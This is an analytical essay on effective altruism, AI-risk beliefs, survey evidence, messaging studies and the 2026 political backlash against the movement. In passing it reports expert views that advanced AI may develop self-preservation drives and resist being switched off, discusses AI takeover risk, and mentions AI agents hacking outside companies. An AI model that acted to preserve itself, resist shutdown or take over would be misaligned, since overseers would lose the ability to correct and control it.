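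AE Studio's 2024 surveys offer weak evidence that anxious people are more likely to join effective altruism and AI alignment. Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. The company suggests that this may be part of what draws them to these causes. Personality changes slowly, so many of them were probably anxious before they joined. But regularly thinking about extinction could make anyone more anxious, and both groups also scored higher on extraversion, which has no obvious connection with fear of AI.

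### How a group can count the same reason several times

Friends can influence each other's views without anyone being weak-willed or dishonest. A friend's opinion is often evidence, especially if she has studied the subject. Relying on friends' opinions becomes a problem when people lose track of where those opinions came from.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Five friends tell her they have looked into it and are worried. She respects them and decides that each judgement should double the odds. If all five reached their judgements independently, the odds should double five times, to 32 to 9, raising her estimate to 78%. But if only one of them studied the question and the other four took that friend's word for it, she has heard one judgement five times, so the odds should double only once, to 2 to 9, or 18%.

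| Independent judgements | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. For example, the other four friends may have read the same paper as the first and each checked a small part of it, so that each should raise the odds by a fifth instead of doubling them. The right answer is then about 32%. But the five friends sound much the same in every version, because they are all sincere and few people remember whether they became worried before or after they heard that their friends were.

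The error can also grow with repetition. If the friend who did the work hears that four clever people agree with her, she may become more confident and tell them she is more confident, although nobody has learned anything new. Ahmed and colleagues had a related concern about researchers who quickly build on one another's unreviewed work.

People can double-count reassurance just as easily. If five colleagues at an AI company tell the same woman not to worry, and she halves the odds each time, her estimate falls from 10% to about 0.3%. If four of them were repeating their manager, it should have fallen only to about 5%. An outsider can make the opposite mistake by assuming that friends must have copied one another. If the five worried friends worked separately, 18% is far too low.

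### What people in AI safety expect

The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed in 2024 generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. They generally did not expect AGI by 2029 but thought their colleagues did, so most felt less urgency than they attributed to others in the field.

Researchers in AE Studio's survey thought their colleagues had short timelines but hadn't adopted short timelines themselves, which doesn't fit a simple account of conformity. The finding does suggest how newcomers might be influenced. Someone who expects AGI in two years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in thirty, so a beginner who reads the forums may hear mostly from people with short timelines and shorten her own to match a consensus that doesn't exist. AE Studio ran the survey only once, so the results can't show whether anyone's timeline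 changed.

More recent figures for the community's leaders come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Fifty-nine people who attended in 2026 agreed to share their answers to a survey from that February. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033. About 22% of respondents put the 50% date at 2030 or earlier, and 73% put it at 2035 or earlier. Several added that they would have given earlier dates for office work alone, since robots that can cut hair or lay bricks may take longer.

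Respondents gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, a wider range than one would expect from groupthink. Some of the spread comes from the question's wording. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought disempowerment much more likely, and another wouldn't call it disempowerment if AIs ran the world in accordance with people's considered wishes. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only 0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

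AI researchers in general have been much less alarmed. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published AI papers almost the same question about extinction and disempowerment, but without the 2100 deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports their median answer as 5% and the mean as 16%. The timelines differed even more. The middle half of the summit's answers ranged from 2031 to 2036, while the middle half of Grace's respondents gave dates for full automation from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120.

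Full automation is a stricter test than the summit's definition of AGI, and AI improved a good deal in the two or more years between the surveys. Even so, one commenter thought that most of the gap came from differences in who answered. That seems likely, because people who think AGI is a century away rarely make a career of AI safety, let alone become leaders in it. But nobody seems to have asked both groups the same question in the same year.

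One critic of the summit survey argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they already accepted a certain circle's ideas, given them memos by some of its most central members, polled them, and then announced what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. He guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning researchers, and people at Anthropic.

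The organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser lacked complete data on this. Attendees' votes had also soon determined which memos were prominent, and some that the organisers had promoted did worse than others.

The complaint about memos applies mainly to the survey's questions about which risks need more work. Several memos argued for more work on the risk that people will use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Respondents leaned slightly towards less work on the risk that AI itself will take over, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Memos about people seizing power give readers no obvious reason to expect AGI sooner, so they probably affected respondents' timelines less than the choice of whom to invite did.

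The narrow range of dates also doesn't imply confidence. Each person gave the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, and these years can be close together even if everyone is very unsure. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of artificial superintelligence.

### What other AI experts think

If members are more worried because they know more, other AI experts should become more worried as they learn about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Their opinions formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, thought talk of catastrophe was overstated, and believed that people can always switch off a machine that misbehaves. Others expected advanced AI to develop its own drives, such as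 self-preservation.

Experts in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

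The correlations are too weak to support much of that. Knowledge of instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks overstated, and knowledge of the alignment problem, the most basic concept on the list, accounts for about 1%. The better predictors are specialist terms, which people mostly learn because they are already interested in AI risk. Experts who dismissed the subject early would be unlikely to have learned them. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work. They knew the terms and were worried, so they may have produced part of the correlation on their own.

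Field also tested whether information would change participants' opinions. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, one from Bill Joy's essay, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of the texts. Only 87 participants got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect, and reading a few pages is not equivalent to months of study. Still, if experts were unconcerned mainly because they lacked information, Russell's excerpt would probably have changed their opinions a little more.

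Still, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. 43% also thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that a 2% chance of disaster deserves serious work and that Yudkowsky exaggerates the risk.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. It reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. About 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities. They argue that Grace's survey treated researchers as if they could foresee the future, and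 left them no room to describe the danger in their own terms.

An open question avoids prompting people to mention extinction, but asking for only one worry can hide others they take seriously. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median in Grace's survey, might reasonably write "misinformation" because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted related fears separately. Another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, and 1% the disempowerment of humans. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10%, nearly as many as malicious use, though some answers may fall under more than one heading.

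Even at 10%, most of the profession is worried about something else, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Part of the disagreement over extinction is therefore about whether anyone will build a machine capable of causing it, and the evidence on that has changed since the summer of 2024.

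### The case that urgency follows the evidence

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on the company's models, computing power and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI itself, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

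Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Even the low figures matter for timelines. Suppose a forecaster thought in 2025 that AGI was ten years away at the old pace. It would take 7.7 years at 1.3 times that pace, five years at twice the pace, and 3.3 years at three times the pace. If the faster pace lasts and progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work, she should shorten her timeline whatever her friends think.

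METR isn't entirely an outsider. It grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and shared assumptions could affect how its staff interpret ambiguous data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff had found most informative. Readers must therefore take part of the conclusion on trust, and people who repeat it add no evidence to METR's judgement.

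METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, which suggests that METR's staff weren't merely passing on alarm. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Urgency now extends beyond the people with the least to lose. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) places the finding within a wider debate in which company leaders had called for a slowdown in September.

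Dylan Matthews makes a broader case from the community's record. In 2015 he reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, and that the people worried about AI have often been right. He points to Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who at the end of 2024 made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025. Their main error was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did. Forecasts like these are good evidence for the knowledge explanation because anyone can check them against what happened.

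Even some sceptics accept this part of the argument. One commenter, who had once found a forecast of AGI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic, conceded that the community had been right about the speed of progress and called this a huge change in his view. He left aside whether the community had done much to reduce the risk. Another commenter had seen no strong evidence that it had, and a third said early warnings about AI might have done harm by drawing ambitious people into a race to build it.

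Someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about how dangerous it is. Nearly everyone in the community expected that today's systems would not cause a catastrophe, and so did nearly everyone who thinks there will never be one, so the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't favour either side much. Matthews is careful to separate the two questions. He says he was wrong to dismiss AI's importance, and he notes that the people he met in 2015 disagreed about its dangers. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose forecasts turned out badly. The people he remembers best from 2015 are those whose predictions proved right, and a fair assessment would need to include everyone else's predictions too.

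### Whether talk of extinction moves the public

People who feel that a danger is urgent want others to feel it too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to convey that urgency. People avoid reminders of their own death and react to them by defending their existing beliefs. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also respond best to things they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with an event that has never happened. On this view, people in AI safety are unusual because warnings of extinction did move them, and they wrongly expect everyone else to react the same way.

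In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested eighteen messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most age groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

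This method forces people to choose between messages, so it shows which ones they prefer but not whether any of them works. Even if all six themes had moved people to act, one would still have come last. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average considerably. This happened to mental health because of a badly received line about an AI therapist, and something similar could have happened to existential risk. Nobody in the study signed a petition or called a politician, and a message can evidently do well in this kind of comparison without leading to political action. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

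Trippenbach and colleagues also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data is better evidence of behaviour than a forced choice, but this data shows what people did after one kind of news story, and there hasn't been a comparable event for extinction.

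Two experiments measured whether warnings change people's opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, these readers thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence that testing could make it safe.

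Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions about the effect on society had changed than if they hadn't. The Bayes factor for a change in opinions about safety testing was 37. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive, although this belief is the closest to what AI-risk advocates want to convey. The group was small, and its members answered different questions about control before and after reading, which would make a real change harder to see.

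Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 filled in matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming nobody restrained the AI companies, rose from about 50% to about 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median happened to cross from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 51% to 57%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 didn't change them.

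Newcomers' estimates changed most after the talk. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about AI risk before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject had given much the same estimates as people who knew little, so in this audience greater familiarity did not go with greater alarm. An hour with a persuasive speaker did raise the newcomers' estimates, but they also heard new arguments, so either knowledge or influence could explain the change. Kestin and Soares could have separated the two by sending a transcript to similar people to read at home.

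The study has other weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. But the results count against the idea that people shut out any mention of extinction. After the event, 85% strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, up from 73%.

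Extinction messages can therefore change some people's opinions, at least for an evening, and still be less effective than messages about jobs at getting strangers to act. Hou's readers lost confidence in safety testing, which might lead them to support a halt or to give up. Giving up is a real possibility, since Benford's disarmament activists felt less able to prevent nuclear war the more they stressed its horrors, but nobody asked Hou's readers which reaction they had.

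Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue and so lead to laws that also reduce the largest risks. That may happen, but parents who join a campaign to protect children from chatbots could also get the law they want and stop campaigning, leaving companies free to train whatever models they like. MacAskill's objection to convenient substitutes applies here too, and the message test can't resolve it because the test ended before anyone had campaigned for anything.

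### Remedies for groupthink

The easiest remedy is to collect opinions before people have heard one another's. The summit's organisers could have asked for estimates before sending out any memos, asked again at the end, and published both sets. They could also have asked each person for two opinions, one ignoring her friends' views and one taking them into account. Anyone combining the group's judgements should use the first opinion, but a newcomer making her own decisions should probably use the second, because her unaided opinion may not be very good.

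Organisers can also invite people who disagree. One commenter on the summit survey proposed judging such a meeting by whether it includes the few strongest critics of the consensus from each outlook, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI, Yudkowsky, or Dan Hendrycks. He expected the summit to score somewhere in the middle. But all three are very worried about AI, so inviting them would help more with disagreements about strategy than with the question of whether everyone is too worried. To address that question, organisers would need to invite some of the 43% of Field's experts who think the risks are overstated.

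Betting gives people a reason to examine their own confidence. Nobody can collect on a bet after the world ends, so the sceptic has to pay first. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and she repays $200 in ten years if humanity survives. If she could otherwise borrow at 4% a year, she would owe $148 on a $100 loan by then. The bet is therefore good for her only if she puts her chance of having to repay below 74%, and so the risk of catastrophe within the decade above 26%. Someone who talks as if doom were near but refuses such terms may believe it less than she thinks, though she may also just dislike debt. One commenter asked two safety researchers whether any bet against short timelines would suit both sides.

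AE Studio's method of asking people what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe is also useful here. It takes almost no effort, and publishing the difference lets members see when they have been deferring to a majority that doesn't exist.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for research, including independent verification of important claims and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories could use it to score papers. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the scoring had an agreement statistic of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but it doesn't show that the code makes research more accurate. In Navaie's small pilot, none of the ten papers cited outside checks, but nine discussed their limitations properly.

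A laboratory that adopts the code alone will publish more slowly than its rivals, so Navaie treats adoption as a problem that institutions have to solve together. Funders are best placed to require it, but they are also part of the difficulty. Coefficient Giving may supply more than half of the field's donations in 2026, and two researchers who depend on its grants, trained on the same fellowship and share an office are not very independent of each other. A funder would learn more by paying a machine learning professor who thinks the danger is overstated to try to reproduce an alarming result. She would need more time and explanation than a close colleague would, but if she got the same result, it would be much harder to attribute it to the influence of friends.

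## How critics and opponents use the link to effective altruism

Some people attack effective altruism because they think its ideas are wrong. Others want to defeat a policy, such as a law on testing AI models, and hope voters will like the policy less once they hear who supports it. To tell the two apart, it helps to imagine that a truckers' union had proposed the same law, because only objections to the law's effects would still apply.

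Knowing who backs a policy can still be useful, although it doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous. A legislator who can't check a technical claim herself has good reason to ask who paid for the research, and a campaign misleads ordinary voters if it claims to speak for them when a few donors are behind it.

### Gebru, Torres and TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru published her article on effective altruism in *Wired* in November 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed. She argued that donors who said they feared a dangerous superintelligence were funding companies trying to build one. Bankman-Fried's businesses, for example, had put about $500 million into Anthropic. She thought large language models were already harming people, and that the money would do more good if spent on smaller systems built for the needs of particular communities. Gebru named the donors because she objected to what their money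 did, and the same objection would apply to an oil company that funded the same laboratories.

In 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres made a broader argument in a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Singularitarians look forward to superintelligence, and cosmists hope that humans or their successors will spread through space.) Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics and explain much of the effort to build AGI.

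Gebru and Torres rely largely on historical evidence. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. The same people were active in several of the movements. Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, co-founded a transhumanist association and became a leading longtermist. In a 1996 message to that list he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he apologised for it in 2023. Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with a defined purpose.

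In 2023, the transhumanist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh replied that grouping these movements under one acronym worked like a conspiracy theory and left out transhumanism's left-wing strands. The group also includes people who want opposite things, since Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence and many singularitarians want it soon. Gebru and Torres answer that hope of utopia and fear of apocalypse go together, and that the fear has driven people to build AGI before somebody worse does. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic fits that account fairly well.

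The harder problem for the thesis is that an idea can have ugly origins and still be true. Ronald Fisher, who invented much of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, and medical researchers still use his methods. The fear of AI also has other origins, as Wiener and Posner show. The engineering argument doesn't depend on the history, and some people who want a halt to AGI would agree with that argument.

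History might still explain which harms researchers in a field choose to study. Silva (2026) and co-author Serena Oduro tested this in *Whose Safety?* by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%, overtaking ethics research. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

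Some of this follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in exactly one category, defining ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore almost always count as ethics. Other machine learning researchers neglect race too. The study found 254 papers focused on race, 55% of them at three ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the other seven conferences, or about one in 600. AI safety may have picked up this neglect from computer science rather than from effective altruism.

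But the study also has evidence from outside the conferences. AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers that would make them hold back a model, mostly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found only two frameworks, from NVIDIA and Cohere, that include discrimination. Someone who thinks discrimination can be catastrophic has a real disagreement with the other companies, whatever anyone at those companies thinks of eugenics.

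Other critics focus on money and power. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues from the left, in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the wealth and power they already wanted. That could be true of some donors, but it would only explain why they like the movement's arguments.

### FTX, the OpenAI board and SB 1047

The movement's opponents can point to the well-known crimes of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023 and a judge sentenced to 25 years in prison. His crimes are a fair reason to doubt how well effective altruists judged their donors, and perhaps to worry about people who take huge risks for the greater good, but they are irrelevant to whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine.

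Most Americans never connected FTX with effective altruism because they hadn't heard of effective altruism. In an October 2023 survey, about 16% of adults would have claimed to know the term, but only about 3% seemed to know it when researchers checked, and about 1% passed a stricter check. The results, relayed by the Nonlinear Library, a podcast of EA Forum posts, were roughly the same as in May 2022, before FTX collapsed.

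Rethink Priorities got similar answers from about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a name the researchers had made up. The researchers estimated that 1–2% really knew what effective altruism was. Of those, 65–70% liked it. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower, at about 4.5 on average compared with 5.5 for the rest. This comparison probably rests on only about a hundred people, because so few knew of effective altruism, and those who had heard of FTX may differ from the others in many other ways.

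The damage was greater among people who already knew the movement. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. Journalists and politicians' staff are much more likely than the average voter to know the name, so attacks on it can matter in Washington even if they mean nothing to most of the country.

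A year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The other two, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, but the board had said only that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it. Toner has since said that he withheld information from the board and misled it. OpenAI later hired a law firm to investigate, and the company's summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The link to effective altruism therefore explains the vote poorly, but it gave people who had never heard of the board a simple story about ideologues who had nearly destroyed a successful company.

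Some opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, presented it as the work of doomers and effective altruists. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety plans against disasters such as mass deaths if their AI models cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Opponents also made arguments that did not depend on who was behind the bill, for instance that it would discourage companies from releasing models for others to modify.

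One attack on a backer of the bill was fair. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, had co-founded a company that tests the safety of AI models and might have gained customers if the bill passed. After critics pointed out this specific conflict of interest, he removed it by giving up his stake. Someone criticized for once taking a grant from a donor whom other people dislike cannot undo having taken it.

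The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and he didn't mention effective altruism. A year later he signed a milder law by Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the vetoed bill. The attacks may have made the veto easier, but the industry's lobbying and the opposition of prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi explain it at least as well.

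### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, extended the argument from one bill to public opinion. According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with $1 billion. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favoured strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

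The amount is plausible, since Coefficient Giving's AI grants up to 2023 and its commitments for 2024 and 2025 add up to about $850 million. But much of that paid for training and technical research, such as studies of how language models work internally. Hardly anyone outside the field hears about this work, so it is an unlikely way to frighten voters.

Trends in public distrust of AI don't look like the result of a successful propaganda campaign, because distrust has not consistently grown with donors' spending. Gallup (2026) found that in 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 31%, even though Coefficient's spending had grown rapidly. It rose to 39% in 2026, when spending grew again, but by then people also had more experience of AI and more reason to worry about their jobs. These figures don't rule out some influence from donors.

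The charge of fakery has more substance when it concerns a particular group, such as Humans First, which campaigns for limits on AI among Trump's supporters. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had helped to start the group, and that some Trump allies suspected it of being "astroturf", a donors' campaign passed off as a popular one. Voters can reasonably want to know who helped to start the group. But Bannon had his own reasons for distrusting AI companies, and nobody has shown that the people who signed were insincere.

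Sacks's side also has large donors. Leading the Future, an industry campaign group, had more than $100 million to spend on candidates who oppose strict regulation. Anyone who dismisses a warning about AI because of who paid for it should be equally suspicious of reassurance from investors in AI companies.

### September 2026

By the second week of September 2026, AI agents had hacked several outside companies, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the responses in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman also agreed, but said he meant slower progress, not a stop. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slowing down.

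Sacks answered that if the AI companies were frightened by their unreleased models, they should slow down without asking anyone's permission. He suspected that they wanted rules to protect them from competitors, or that the whole thing was "an election-season psyop". Vice President JD Vance similarly said that people who think they are building Frankenstein's monster should stop. Apart from the psyop claim, these are arguments about policy. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. That reply is weaker when the heads of four leading companies all say they want to slow down, though an agreement among them still wouldn't bind Meta or the Chinese laboratories.

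On Monday 14 September, Trump posted repeatedly about AI on his social network. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump called the warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not take over.

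A hoax requires people who don't believe what they are saying. Some executives may have exaggerated, but a researcher who resigns over a danger is unlikely to have made it up. Musk and Altman are also unlikely conspirators, since they had spent years fighting each other in court. Altman had also been briefly ousted by a board that critics called a nest of effective altruists.

At about the same time, a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, traces the post to @DoWCTO, the account of the department's chief technology officer. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes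 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission.

The slogan has nothing to do with AI, so agreeing with it gives a reader no reason to think AI is safe. The administration opposed a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and it could have made that argument without mentioning effective altruism.

The following week, a memo by a political adviser to Trump began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser doesn't work for the White House, so news reports that called the document a "White House memo" slightly overstated its authority. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that the movement put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp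 over families" and hypothetical future people over the living.

According to Curi and Caputo, the memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who "built the [EA] network". The memo is often said to have called him a founder of effective altruism, but the phrase "founding father" is the reporters' own. Calling him a founder would be false, since the movement's founders are usually said to be Toby Ord and William MacAskill, whom Forlini also names. Saying he "built the network" exaggerates something true, because he had close ties to the movement in its early years. He now says he isn't a member.

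The memo distorts effective altruists' values in much the same way. Impartiality means giving foreigners the same weight as citizens, not more, though much of the movement's money goes abroad because it saves more lives there. Some effective altruists do work on the welfare of shrimp, and longtermists do care about people who don't exist yet. But people can want AI slowed down without sharing these values. The memo also listed abortion and veganism, without tying either to Amodei.

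Politics and personal dislike evidently also played a part. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird". Effective altruists are also an easy target for a Republican administration. About 70% lean left, and most are young, white, male and highly educated, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites.

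Newspapers took up the theme in October. The *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult", and the *Daily Caller* called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) described a network of campaign groups, philanthropies and non-profits that had planned to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Such a network exists, and its members do coordinate. This would be a scandal if they had hidden it or lied about the danger, but most political movements coordinate and plan their campaigns in advance.

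### The reply that critics judge the movement by a loud minority

Some effective altruists answered that their opponents had mistaken a few people for the whole movement. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, listed work unrelated to AI. GiveWell estimates that the charities it recommends have saved about 340,000 lives, and effective altruists also funded campaigns against lead paint and for bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides. She wrote that most people she knew in AI safety worked on practical matters such as computer chips and cybersecurity. She called those who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity a "loud minority" and noted that MacAskill had found Yudkowsky and Soares's book disappointing.

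The available surveys partly support her. The median leader at the Summit on Existential Security gave a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so most of them don't belong to that minority. But most voters would probably call someone with that estimate a doomer too. Few effective altruists are nearly certain of doom, though the EA Survey found that many are seriously worried about AI.

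Olvera also suspects that many of the most alarming speakers knowingly exaggerate the risk to make people act. She bases this on conversations, and it would be hard to prove. If she is right, Sacks has a point about some of them.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that it would be false to say effective altruism is AI safety. He added that for many years global health had received much more money than AI. That is a fair account of the past, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving is spending about as much on AI safety as on global health.

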